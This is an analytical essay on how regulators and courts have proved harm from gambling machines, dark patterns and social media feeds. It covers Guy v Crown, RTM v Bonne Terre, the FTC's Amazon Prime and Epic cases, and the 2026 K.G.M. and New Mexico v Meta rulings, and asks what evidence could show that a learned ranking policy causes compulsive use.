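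Gambling regulators also use spending to trigger checks on customers. Since February 2025, online operators have had to check public records for signs such as bankruptcy once a customer's net deposits pass £150 in 30 days. In July 2026 the Gambling Commission decided to phase in fuller assessments for high spenders (Dawson, 2026, *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments*). Operators can use these checks to identify financial trouble without anyone having to decide whether a customer has lost control. A video company could set a similar trigger for use on school nights, but no public record would show whether a teenager was losing sleep.

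### Certifying a machine

A laboratory can certify a slot machine because the game has a fixed set of outcomes. The Federal Court of Australia's *Guy v Crown Melbourne Limited (No 2)* (2018) describes one such machine, Dolphin Treasure, in detail. It shows five animated reels, four with 30 stopping positions and one with 44. The number of possible results is therefore

$$30^4\times44 = 35{,}640{,}000$$

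Ignoring special features such as free games, an engineer can add up the prizes for every result of a one-credit bet on one line and divide by 35,640,000. This gives the return to player, the share of stakes that the machine pays back in the long run. Victoria required this to be at least 87%.

A laboratory typically proceeds as follows:

1. It reads the source code and confirms that this code produces the program it is testing.
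2. It draws a very large number of results from the random number generator and checks that each position comes up as often as it should, whatever happened on earlier spins.
3. It calculates the return to player and compares this with simulated play.
4. It checks the display and controls against the standard. In Victoria, for instance, a spin had to last at least 2.14 seconds, and the screen could not improperly suggest a near miss.
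5. It records a digital fingerprint of the approved program, so that an inspector can later confirm that a machine on the casino floor is running the same one.

A learned policy has no such list of outcomes. It chooses what to show next based on what each user has just done, and its stock of clips keeps changing. Under Victoria's rule on varied games, a company that retrained its policy every night would lose its approval each time. A regulator could instead approve the reward, the inputs and a fixed set of tests, and let the company launch any version that passes. The US Food and Drug Administration already authorises some medical software together with an agreed plan for later changes. But an experiment on compulsive use takes months, and the company will have replaced the version under test by then. Each version would therefore need a quick audit, and a long-running experiment would be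 needed to check whether passing these audits predicts less compulsion.

The laboratory that certifies a slot machine checks that the odds are honest, but it also doesn't test whether people can stop playing. One of Victoria's rules may even have encouraged a feature that Britain later restricted. The rule capped how much a game's payouts could vary, and a designer at Aristocrat, which makes Dolphin Treasure, testified that this pushed designers towards frequent small prizes. On a game with many lines, such prizes are often smaller than the total stake.

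### What happened when gamblers sued

Shonica Guy, who had struggled to stop playing slot machines, sued Aristocrat and the Melbourne casino Crown over the Dolphin Treasure machine. She argued that its uneven reels misled players about their odds, and that its features, including celebrating payouts smaller than the bet, exploited people vulnerable to addiction. Justice Mortimer dismissed the case in February 2018. She found that the reels did not convey the false impressions Guy alleged, and she also rejected the exploitation claim.

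Guy did not identify a victim. She gave no evidence of ever having visited Crown's casino, and none of her witnesses could show that its 38 Dolphin Treasure machines had exploited them. Someone suing over a feed could avoid this problem by using the company's logs to show what they had watched and when.

The judge also accepted expert evidence that people with gambling disorder can still make voluntary decisions in their own interests. The experts cited how ingeniously such people find cash and hide their losses. This seems a poor argument about compulsion, since lying about gambling is a symptom of the disorder, and a person can plan carefully to do something they wish they could stop doing. But Guy needed to show a "special disadvantage", which in Australian law means a serious inability to judge one's own interests, and impaired control did not meet that standard. A test of compulsive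 use should therefore require proof that someone struggles to control their use, rather than proof that they cannot choose.

Finally, the regulator had approved the machine under detailed fairness rules, and both companies had complied with them. The judge also relied on the information available to players, such as brochures and the running totals on the screen. Later research by Britain's regulator gives some reason to doubt how much such information helps. According to *Gambling Commission Research Says Available Information Is Not Informed Choice* (Tupikova, 2026), the research found that players did not always feel informed when information was available.

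Staff at Crown's casino looked for 13 signs of trouble, such as gambling for long periods without a break and frequent trips to the cash machine. This helped the case against Crown, because the judge accepted it as evidence that the casino could identify people who were struggling. But she also counted the help it offered them in Crown's favour. She did not decide whether the machine's features contribute to gambling disorder, which she called a question "of some moment well beyond the confines of this case", so the judgment is not evidence that slot machine design is harmless.

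In *RTM v Bonne Terre*, an anonymous British claimant sued Sky Betting and Gaming over its use of his data, not the design of a game. The company had profiled him and sent him targeted marketing between 2017 and 2019, when he was a problem gambler. He said this had made him gamble and lose more. In January 2025 the High Court held that, although he had clicked the consent buttons, he had not validly consented because his craving to gamble had impaired his choice.

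The Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026) overturned that ruling on 21 April 2026. It held that the test of consent is objective. A company must show that the customer signified agreement by an action, such as ticking a box, and that this agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Neither the customer's private state of mind nor the company's knowledge of his gambling is relevant to consent. Lord Justice Warby reasoned that companies could never be sure of complying with a rule that depended on an addiction they could not discover. He also objected that the High Court had treated consent as a matter of degree, when "neither the units of measurement nor the threshold can be clearly identified". A test of compulsive use will face the same objection unless it specifies its units of measurement and its threshold.

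The appeal left another argument open. Warby suggested that using someone's data might be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that a condition was overbearing the person's will. A court could then consider whether the company had broken the Gambling Commission's code. Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026) advises organisations to watch this argument. Markers of harm would be the obvious evidence of what a company should have known, and a feed's records of dismissed break reminders and repeated late-night use could serve the same purpose.

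The Court of Appeal sent RTM's case back to the High Court, where his unfairness claims remained unresolved. The trial had dealt only with liability, so the judge had not decided whether the marketing made him gamble more. The appeal judges also found no evidence that cookie data was used in the marketing he complained about, since the company had built its profiles mainly from his transactions. A claimant who blames a learned policy will likewise have to show which data it used.

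Breaking a regulator's code does not automatically entitle a customer to compensation. 3VB's *Court of Appeal Judgment in “Landmark” Gambling Dispute* describes the case of a Betfair customer who said the company had broken its licence codes and knew or should have known he was a problem gambler. He lost his appeal in December 2025.

### Should regulators of feeds copy the method?

Gambling is easier to regulate than social media feeds for three reasons. British gambling companies need a licence, which the Gambling Commission can take away, while social media companies don't need one. Gambling companies' accounts record exactly how much money each customer has lost, but an hour spent watching videos may be a loss to the user or time well spent. Clinicians have also agreed on criteria for gambling disorder, but not for compulsive use of a feed.

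There is still a good argument for copying the method, because little of it depends on diagnosing anyone. The Commission could ban autoplay without knowing which players had gambling disorder, and companies that run feeds also keep the kinds of records that were most revealing in the Entain case. A regulator could require those companies to monitor late-night use and failed attempts to cut down, respond to them, and measure whether the response helped. It would not need a licensing system, since the EU's Digital Services Act already imposes duties and large fines on platforms without one.

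Defenders of feeds can reply that gambling rules rely on the diagnosis indirectly. Regulators can justify crude limits because decades of research and treatment have established that gambling ruins some people, and because a slower slot machine deprives nobody of much. But a slower or less personal feed might deprive people of news, friends and hobbies, and in the United States it might restrict speech. Monitoring also has drawbacks, because a company would have to analyse every teenager's night-time use to find those who are struggling, and it could use the same signals to keep them watching.

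This reply is persuasive against copying the numerical limits, since nobody has found a feed's equivalent of 2.5 seconds or £5, but less so against a duty to notice and respond to warning signs. Feed companies already collect most of the necessary data, the law could forbid them to use it to optimise engagement, and an unnecessary break reminder is only a small inconvenience to a user. A breach would show that a company had ignored warning signs, though a claimant would still need other evidence that the policy had caused those signs. Any such law should also say that compliance is no defence to a private claim, or companies will rely on their approval as Crown and Aristocrat did.

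## What proof have dark-pattern cases required?

Consumer protection law lets regulators act without a licensing system or a diagnosis. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses it against dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices, and the FTC can rely on either ground.

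### Deception and unfairness

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone. If the company aims the practice at children, the FTC asks how a reasonable child would understand it.

A deception claim works against a feed only when the company has misled people about it. If a feed keeps a teenager awake but the company has told her nothing false and concealed nothing important, it hasn't deceived her. The claim is stronger if the company advertises a time-management tool that proved useless in its own tests, or reassures parents about safety despite contrary findings in its own research, as several states accuse Meta of doing.

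A practice can be unfair whatever the company said about it. Under a policy statement by the FTC (1980), an unfair injury to consumers must be substantial, consumers must not have been able to reasonably avoid it, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. Congress wrote these conditions into the FTC Act in 1994. The FTC has since acknowledged that in the 1970s it misused its power over unfair practices to legislate against whatever it saw as a violation of public policy. Under the 1994 law, public policy can support a finding of unfairness but cannot be its main basis. The FTC could therefore cite Vermont's and South Carolina's laws on compulsive use as evidence, but it would still have to prove the injury.

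### Is lost time an injury?

The FTC wrote that substantial injury usually involves money, that risks to health and safety can also count, and that emotional harm ordinarily does not. It also excluded "trivial or merely speculative harms". Half an hour of unwanted clips costs the user no money and may well look trivial, but the FTC added in a footnote that a small harm to many people can be substantial. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a case about unauthorised cheques, the Ninth Circuit counted the time and trouble that victims spent recovering their money. The victims had lost money first, however, so a court could still refuse to count lost time alone.

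A regulator could try to price users' time. People in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep a limit-setting tool for three weeks. That is about $73 per person a year, or $73 million a year for every million users like them. The regulator would still have to show how much of this one company's policy caused.

Lost sleep is a safer basis for a claim than lost time because it is a health effect. A judge who thinks scrolling is no worse than watching television will still accept that a thirteen-year-old needs sleep.

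When the company argues that people enjoy its app, only the benefits of the disputed practice are relevant. When the FTC acted against Apple in 2014 over children's in-app purchases, its majority weighed the benefits of the disputed billing practice, not those of Apple's products as a whole. For a feed, the equivalent is whatever users gain from the audited policy over a workable alternative.

### Could the user have closed the app?

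The hardest condition to meet is that users could not have avoided the harm, because they can close the app at any moment for free. *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, by Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues, describes sceptics who argue that motivated consumers can and will protect themselves. That argument is more persuasive for a feed than for a confusing checkout page, because people usually know when they are scrolling.

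The FTC answers part of this objection. It acts against a seller that "creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to free choice, though it does not second-guess consumers' decisions. One of its examples is a dance studio whose salesmen refused to let customers leave the room until they signed a contract. Those customers could presumably have held out, so the injury need not be impossible to avoid. The FTC also accepts that some precautions, such as hiring an expert to test every product, are too expensive to be practical.

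American courts ask whether consumers had reason to anticipate the harm and the means to avoid it. Many users can anticipate it, since Allcott and colleagues' participants predicted their own use fairly well. The parties would mainly dispute whether users had the means to avoid it. A company can point to the time limits that most phones offer for free, and the regulator can reply that TikTok's own prompt barely reduced teenagers' use. But the firmer limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment did reduce use, so a judge could reasonably find that many adults can avoid some of the harm.

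The case is stronger for children. The FTC treats undue influence over "highly susceptible classes of purchasers" as unfair when it is coercive and causes significant injury, and gives the example of selling fake cures to cancer patients. A child's failed attempts to stop are good evidence, because they show that she tried to avoid the harm and couldn't. Evidence that the feed became more gripping when she tried to leave would be even better, because it would show that the company's own system created the obstacle.

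### Amazon Prime

Amazon Prime is a subscription for fast delivery, video and other services. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people in Prime without their consent and then obstructed those who tried to cancel. On one version of the checkout page, an orange button offering free two-day shipping also enrolled the shopper in Prime. To decline, the shopper had to find a less conspicuous link. Joining took one or two clicks, while cancelling took six, spread over four pages. Amazon called the cancellation process Iliad, after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War.

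In its case against Amazon, the FTC relied on unfairness and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). ROSCA requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions to disclose the terms clearly before taking billing details, obtain express informed consent, and provide a simple way to cancel. The unfairness claim was that Amazon had charged people without consent. The injury was therefore financial, and the case did not test whether lost time counts as an injury.

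Amazon's own experiments connected the page's design to the sign-ups. In 2018 a team showed a small group of customers a button that mentioned a free trial, a plain "No Thanks" link and a more visible price. Subscriptions fell, and Amazon dropped the changes. It introduced similar changes in September 2020 and reversed them after subscriptions fell again. The public version of the complaint redacts the size of these falls.

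A fall in subscriptions does not prove that Amazon had been tricking people into subscribing, since a plainer button may also be less tempting to someone who understands the offer. Surveys and click data helped rule out that explanation. When Amazon asked people why they were cancelling, some chose "I did not mean to sign up for Amazon Prime". There was also evidence that many people who started cancelling through Iliad but did not finish used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days, so they probably did not want the subscription.

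One internal Amazon document described unintentional enrolment as "an unspoken cancer". Staff remarks like this cannot show how many people a page misled, but they help to prove that the company knew about the problem, as the FTC had to do to obtain civil penalties. Knowledge can also affect whether executives are personally liable. *FTC Secures Key Pretrial Win In Amazon Prime Dark Patterns Lawsuit* (Morton, 2025) reports that the judge made two executives personally liable for any violations the FTC could prove at trial.

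In *Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, Judge John Chun ruled for the FTC on one issue before trial. He found from the sequence of the screens that Amazon had taken billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. He left a jury to decide whether the disclosures were clear, whether customers had given informed consent, and whether cancelling was simple, because Amazon had its own surveys and experts. He also admitted the FTC's survey of Prime subscribers, holding that flaws in its method affected only how much weight it deserved.

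Amazon settled in September 2025, three days after the trial was due to start, so the jury never decided whether the surveys and click data proved lack of consent. The FTC announced a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

### Epic Games

Epic Games makes Fortnite, a free video game in which players can buy costumes and other digital items. The FTC alleged that the game's confusing button layout led players to buy things by accident with a single press, for example while waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview an item. It also alleged that Epic let children run up charges without a parent's involvement. Epic settled in December 2022 and agreed to pay $245 million to customers.

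Complaints were more prominent in this case, as Epic had received more than a million about unauthorised charges, according to Subscription Insider's *FTC Finalizes Order in $520M Settlement with Epic Games*. The FTC also alleged that employees had warned Epic it was wrongly charging "huge" numbers of users, and that Epic had used internal tests to make its cancellation and refund features harder to find. Complaints leave out users who never notice a charge, but a million of them make it difficult to call the mistakes rare or unforeseeable.

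Complaints about a feed would be vaguer than complaints about accidental purchases. A player who bought a costume by accident can name the item, the price and the date, but a teenager who writes that she can't stop scrolling is describing months of behaviour and probably doesn't know how much the feed's ranking contributed to it.

### How many people would have chosen otherwise?

An experiment can measure how many choices a dark pattern changes. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered a large sample of American adults an identity-theft protection plan and led them to believe that they would have to pay for it. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the offer:

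- **Control:** The person could simply accept or decline.
- **Mild:** The page recommended accepting and put the option to decline behind another click. It then asked people who declined to give a reason.
- **Aggressive:** People who tried to decline also had to wait through pages of information and answer a confusingly worded question.

Nobody paid, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards. Strahilevitz (2022) presented the results to California's privacy regulator with an adjustment for people who abandoned the survey.

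| Version | Accepted | Accepted, counting drop-outs as refusals | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | 11% | 11% | None |
| **Mild** | 26% | 25% | 56–58% |
| **Aggressive** | 42% | 37% | 70–74% |

The attributable fraction, calculated here from the acceptance rates, is more than half even for the mild version, so an average person who accepted would probably have refused a plain offer. No experiment has yet established an effect this large on compulsive use of a feed.

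In a preliminary study, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had participants install a browser extension that randomly varied the design of the cookie-consent notices they saw while browsing the web. Hiding options behind an extra click had the largest effect, while purely visual tricks had smaller ones. People accepted all cookies more than half of the time even without a dark pattern, so no design could have doubled the acceptance rate. A court that required a doubling would reject every claim about these notices, even if the design had changed many people's choices.

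Even a large effect does not prove that people are worse off. According to the FTC, Neil Lindsay, then the executive in charge of Prime, told designers that people who joined unknowingly would see what a great programme it was and stay. He may have been right about some of them, but they still had not agreed to pay. Viewers of a free feed pay nothing, so someone suing over it needs evidence other than an unauthorised charge to show that viewers did not want the extra use.

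### From one screen to thousands of clips

A dark pattern distorts an identifiable choice on a screen that a judge can look at. Software can also detect dark patterns. In *Dark Patterns in Online Shopping*, Mathur and colleagues report finding almost 2,000 of them in an automated crawl of more than 11,000 shopping sites. A harmful learned policy would be much harder to find this way, because each clip may be harmless and the harm may come from which clips the policy selects for each person.

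Personalisation does not by itself prevent proof. Amazon also personalised its sign-up page, using factors such as customers' past behaviour and their shopping carts. But the versions had similar buttons and links, so Chun could assess them from examples. A feed's screens also look alike, but their layout does not show how the policy selects clips.

The effect on each choice may also be tiny. Suppose that the audited policy raises the chance that a user continues after each clip from 95% to 96%:

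$$\text{average session: } \frac{1}{1-0.95}=20 \text{ clips} \quad\rightarrow\quad \frac{1}{1-0.96}=25 \text{ clips}$$

Sessions become 25% longer, although nobody could identify the clip that kept the user awake. An experiment that examined one choice per person would need about 6,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas about 30 per group would be enough for the difference between 11% and 42% in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment. Investigators of a feed should therefore measure its cumulative effect, such as excess use or lost sleep over several weeks.

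| Evidence | Use in the Amazon and Epic cases | Use against a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Screenshots** | Showed the wording of buttons and the order of disclosures | Can document autoplay or a hidden time limit, but not how the policy selects clips |
| **Company experiments** | Linked clearer pages to fewer sign-ups | Good evidence of causation if they changed only the policy and measured unwanted use |
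| **Click data** | Showed that people tried to cancel and then did not use the service | Can show overridden limits and reinstalled apps, but heavy use could mean enjoyment or compulsion |
| **Complaints** | Identified charges that people had not intended | Can show that the company had warning, but rarely what caused the problem |
| **Staff messages** | Helped to prove what the company knew | Serve the same purpose, and are equally weak evidence of the effect on users |

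A cancelled improvement is also harder to interpret in a compulsive-use case. Amazon reversed changes that had made its offer clearer, and the sign-ups lost under those changes were a warning that people had not understood the original offer. If a video company abandons a new ranking because watch time fell, the ranking may have reduced compulsive use or just shown people worse clips. The decision counts against the company only if the company had evidence that the new ranking reduced unwanted use or harm without making the service much worse.

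The Amazon method applies most directly to the controls people use to limit their use of an app or leave it. If setting a daily limit takes six screens and removing it takes one tap, a company could give a random group of users a shorter route and measure whether more of them set a limit and keep it than users with the old design. A large increase would be good evidence that the old design had obstructed people who wanted to use the app less. It would also weaken the defence that they could easily have avoided the harm, but it would not show that the policy had caused their compulsive use.

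## What have the American social media trials accepted as proof?

Amazon settled, so no jury ruled on the FTC's evidence, but two juries ruled on evidence about social media in March 2026. On 24 March, jurors in Santa Fe decided that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had broken New Mexico's consumer law by what it told young people, and failed to tell them, about the risks of its apps. The next day, jurors in Los Angeles decided that Meta and YouTube had negligently harmed a young woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. In August, a New Mexico judge held Meta partly responsible for a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers, and Meta settled with most other states. The plaintiffs proved a good deal about harm and about what the companies knew, but they did not prove, and no court required them to prove, that a differently ranked feed would have done less harm.

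### One young woman in Los Angeles

K.G.M. said the attention-grabbing design of YouTube and Instagram had addicted her at a young age, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). She alleged negligence and failure to warn. She also sued Snap and TikTok, which settled before the trial, the ABA Journal reported.

The jurors recorded their conclusions about YouTube on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026):

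- YouTube was negligent in its "design or operation", and this was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.
- YouTube knew, or should have known, that its design or operation was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users would not realise the danger.
- YouTube did not warn users adequately, though a reasonable platform would have, and this too was a substantial factor in causing harm to her.

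California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. A claimant with depression and trouble at home can therefore win without showing that the app was the main cause. An optional last sentence in the instruction adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

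The verdict form does not identify which part of YouTube did the harm. "Design or operation" covers the autoplay, the notifications and the ranking, so jurors who blamed different parts could all have answered yes. They also did not have to decide whether K.G.M. had used the apps compulsively, or more than she wanted to. They may have compared YouTube with a safer version when deciding whether its design or operation was careless, but the form does not record what that version was. For the failure to warn, the natural comparison is the same app with the same ranking and a warning added.

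Ten of the twelve jurors supported the verdict, one more than California requires in a civil case. They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google*, an account by K.G.M.'s lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center. Punitive damages in California require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. The jury therefore needed stronger evidence of the companies' state of mind than of what had harmed K.G.M.

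On 9 June Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found ample evidence for the verdict and the punitive damages, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). A California judge can reweigh the evidence when a losing party asks for a new trial, but should grant one on that ground only if the jury clearly should have decided differently. Kuhl's refusal is therefore good evidence that the verdict was reasonable, though not a second, independent finding that the apps harmed K.G.M.

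Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube had already said it would. Appeal judges generally defer to juries on facts, so the appeals are more likely to depend on questions of law, including what the jury should have heard.

### Which experts a jury may hear

K.G.M. had to prove both that such apps can cause harm and that they had harmed her, and Kuhl had to decide which experts could testify on those questions. California judges make such decisions under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California*, a 2012 ruling by the state's Supreme Court. A small maker of dental implants had sued the university over a clinical trial. Its expert estimated the lost profits at about $200 million to more than $1 billion by comparing the firm with the largest companies in its industry. The trial judge excluded his testimony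 as speculative, and the Supreme Court agreed.

Under *Sargon*, a judge checks whether the expert used material that experts in the field reasonably rely on, and whether that material logically supports the opinion. The judge may not exclude an opinion just because the other side's expert is more convincing. This lets a jury hear contested science, including the dispute over whether social media addiction exists. The federal court that heard the states' case against Meta applies a similar rule. Since December 2023, that rule has expressly required whoever calls an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets its reliability standards.

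A judge who admits an expert's testimony decides only that the method is sound enough to be argued over at trial. An expert on a learned policy would find the tests for admission harder to pass. A psychiatrist can reasonably conclude from interviews and published studies that heavy use of an app contributed to a patient's sleeplessness. But if she adds that the app's ranking caused the heavy use, and none of her material compares one ranking with another, a judge might well exclude that part as speculation. K.G.M. could avoid this problem because her claim covered the design as a whole.

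### Meta's own research in New Mexico

Judge Bryan Biedscheid's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from the New Mexico First Judicial District Court, describes the state's two-part case against Meta. In the first part, a jury considered what Meta had disclosed. To count the violations, jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 had used the apps because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if it had. They settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. This counterfactual estimate concerns how minors would have responded to better information, not to a better feed.

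In the second part, Biedscheid decided without a jury whether Meta's apps were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone. A factory that fouls a town's air is a typical example. Meta's internal documents were among the state's best evidence:

- **2018.** An internal report described autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications as "addictive-like".
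- **May 2020.** A presentation linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions to less time spent. It also observed that teenagers' love of novelty and reward made them "very vulnerable" while their judgment was still developing.
- **August 2022.** A presentation called "Late Night Use" reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviours associated with problematic use. It put the share who used the app at hours likely to displace sleep at 7.4%.
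- **June 2023.** A presentation reported that younger users felt the most interference with their lives, and that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms".

These documents are strong evidence that Meta knew of the risk. The 18.3% figure, which comes from one of Meta's own trial exhibits, is much weaker evidence of how many teenagers used Instagram compulsively. The behaviours it counts, like a gambling operator's markers of harm, also occur in people who are content, and the figure doesn't show what caused them. Biedscheid treated the heaviest 1% of the state's teenage Facebook users, who spent at least 290 minutes a day there, as confirming problematic use. That put too much weight on a simple measure of time, since any app has a top 1% of users.

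Using this research against Meta is somewhat unfair. The European Commission accuses TikTok of disregarding minors' night-time use, while Meta measured it and then had to explain the result in court. But Meta also chose what to do with the result, and possible sleep loss in one teenager in fourteen was reason to investigate the cause.

The state had better evidence about Meta's recommender on sexual exploitation than on compulsive use. In June 2019 Meta tested what Instagram recommended to various users and found that 26% of the people it recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. This is direct evidence of what the recommender did. Biedscheid's judgment cites no comparable evidence about compulsive use, such as a test of whether teenagers who tried to stop scrolling then received more gripping clips.

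Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms, testified that Meta could rank posts differently by training its ranking on educational goals or well-being, asking users more often what they truly value, relying less on impulsive behaviour, and measuring value over the long run. His testimony established that other targets were available, but not how much compulsive use they would prevent or whether teenagers would find the resulting feed worth opening.

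### The estimate that social media caused a fifth of cases

Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, gave the court its most exact figures on causation. He analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico's school pupils, adjusted for other possible causes recorded in the survey, and reviewed published studies. He estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. These children made up 21% of those with at least one concern. The share of cases he attributed to social media varied by problem, from 15% for sleeping under eight hours to 40% for disordered eating in middle school.

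Epidemiologists call such a share a population attributable fraction. If $p$ is the share of people exposed and $RR$ is the relative risk, its simplest form is

$$\frac{p(RR-1)}{1+p(RR-1)}$$

Invented figures can show what an estimate like Ward's means. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 children use social media, that 52% of them have a mental health concern, and that 40% of the other 100 have one. The relative risk is 1.3, so the fraction is

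$$\frac{0.9\times0.3}{1+0.9\times0.3}\approx 21\%$$

If users had the same rate as non-users, there would be 108 fewer cases, equal to about one in ten of all the children and 21% of the 508 who have a concern.

The formula treats the whole difference between users and non-users as the effect of social media. If anxious children are more likely to join, some of the 108 would have been anxious anyway. Ward adjusted for the differences that the survey measured, but he could not adjust for others, and a survey taken at one time is poor evidence of whether the anxiety or the social media use came first. His review of other studies helps with this, because some of them followed children over time.

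The estimate also does not measure what a test of compulsive use must measure. Ward compared children's actual exposure to social media with no exposure, not with exposure to a different feed, and he included every company's apps. He also counted mental health concerns regardless of what led to them, so a girl whose classmates bullied her online would count even if she hardly ever scrolled. The category of concerns must have been broad, because his figures imply that nearly half of the children had at least one.

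In the invented example, social media accounts for 23% of the users' cases. That is too small a share to support an individual claim in a court that requires a doubled risk, but plenty for a state that wants to reduce a population-wide problem.

Meta called several experts in reply. Justin McCrary criticised Ward's analysis, but Biedscheid found McCrary's own presentation of the data incomplete. Laurence Steinberg, Randy Auerbach and Michael Baiocchi testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. Biedscheid thought this approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including testimony from clinicians and experiments in which people who cut back on social media became less lonely and less depressed.

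He was right that a civil claim doesn't need definitive proof. But weighing studies together helps only if they have different weaknesses, and most of these had the same one, which was that they looked at how much people used social media and not at how an app ranked posts. He also remarked that none of the three regularly treats patients, but that has little bearing on how to read a survey.

### How the judge connected the harm to Meta

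Biedscheid concluded that, even without Ward's percentages, more anxiety, depression and lost sleep were the "highly probable result" of Meta's efforts to optimise engagement. He inferred this from the purpose of the features, the vulnerability of teenagers and Meta's own documents. This reasoning shows that harm was foreseeable, but it is weaker proof that harm occurred, because a feature can fail to do what its designers want.

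New Mexico's standard jury instruction, which he used as a guide, defines a cause as something that contributes to the harm and is "reasonably connected as a significant link" to it. A cause may act with other causes. Like the Californian instruction, New Mexico's has an optional clause requiring that the harm would not have happened without that cause.

Meta argued that it was only one company among many, and that New Mexico's teenagers also faced poverty, violence and abuse. A national survey in evidence had found that 50% of American teenagers used Instagram daily and 20% used Facebook, compared with 73% for YouTube and 57% for TikTok. Biedscheid responded by citing a Californian case in which paint companies had to help clean up lead paint although each had contributed only part of it. He also relied on the rule that a defendant is liable for the full harm it causes, even if the victim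 was unusually fragile.

To connect the harm to Meta in particular, he relied on educators who said that Instagram caused more trouble in their schools than other apps did. An assistant principal can tell a court which app her pupils are fighting over, but she cannot know whether they would have fought less if the app had shown posts in date order.

The nuisance also covered much more than compulsive use, including bullying, sexual extortion, disrupted lessons and extra work for the police. A finding that Meta's apps contributed to the nuisance as a whole therefore does not establish that the ranking made anyone scroll compulsively.

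### Money and time limits, but no new algorithm

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, of which $420 million would go towards treatment. The state had proposed a 15-year programme, but he allowed five years because a longer programme would treat harm that did not yet exist. He also reduced the amount to reflect Meta's share of the market. Market share is a convenient way to divide costs between companies, but an app with fewer users could do more harm to each of them.

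He also ordered limits for users under 18 in New Mexico:

- They may use Facebook and Instagram for no more than 90 hours a month in total, or about three hours a day.
- Meta may not send them push notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., or during school hours in term time, apart from messages from people they know and urgent alerts.
- Meta must hide the number of likes on posts unless a parent agrees to show it.

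A time limit is easy to check but poorly targeted at compulsive use. It stops a girl who spends four hours a day running a school photography account, but not a boy who scrolls from midnight to 2 a.m. and wishes he were asleep.

Biedscheid agreed with the state that autoplay, infinite scroll, likes and algorithmic recommendations combine to encourage addictive or problematic behaviour, and found the product "irresistibly compelling" for many people. But he did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or the ranking. He reasoned that restricting only Meta could drive teenagers to competitors that were not in court, and that controlling how Meta displays posts might violate its right to free speech and Section 230, a federal law. He also objected that the state's requests about the algorithm were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable".

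Better evidence could meet the last objection. Biedscheid did restrict Meta's recommendations in one respect, by forbidding it to recommend a minor's account to an adult who has no connection with that minor. Anyone with access to the logs can count violations of that order, but they couldn't count violations of a request to rank for well-being until somebody defined well-being and set a required level.

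Biedscheid rejected a proposed child safety monitor for much the same reason. Meta had compared itself to a factory, and he reasoned that a factory inspector usually measures known pollutants against known limits, whereas this monitor would have chosen both. Lord Justice Warby made a similar complaint about impaired consent in the British gambling case.

### Can a court separate design from content?

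Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 to protect websites from liability for what their users post. It bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a teenager becomes ill after watching clips that praise starvation, she generally cannot sue the app for failing to remove them, because deciding what to remove is a publisher's job. Plaintiffs therefore argue that an app's design harmed them, whatever content it showed them.

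Courts deal with this argument by examining the duty the company allegedly breached. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving, because Snap could have removed the filter without reviewing anybody's posts. Nevada's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2025 when it let the state sue TikTok over addictive features, because the alleged duty was to provide a reasonably safe app, not to edit its videos.

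Kuhl took the same view of K.G.M.'s case. She told the jury not to base its decision on the content K.G.M. had seen. In June she wrote that there was substantial evidence of harm from Instagram's design features "regardless of any content", as quoted in *Meta, YouTube Denied New Trial After $6M Addiction Verdict* (2026).

The law need not treat features and content alike just because the features do nothing without content. A manufacturer is responsible for faulty brakes even though they hurt nobody until someone drives the car. This dependence on content is still the best criticism of separating the two. If autoplay harms people only when the clips are gripping, a jury that blames autoplay is, in effect, also blaming the clips. That seems right as a description of how compulsion works, and it matches Kleinberg and colleagues' point that autoplay's effect depends on what it plays.

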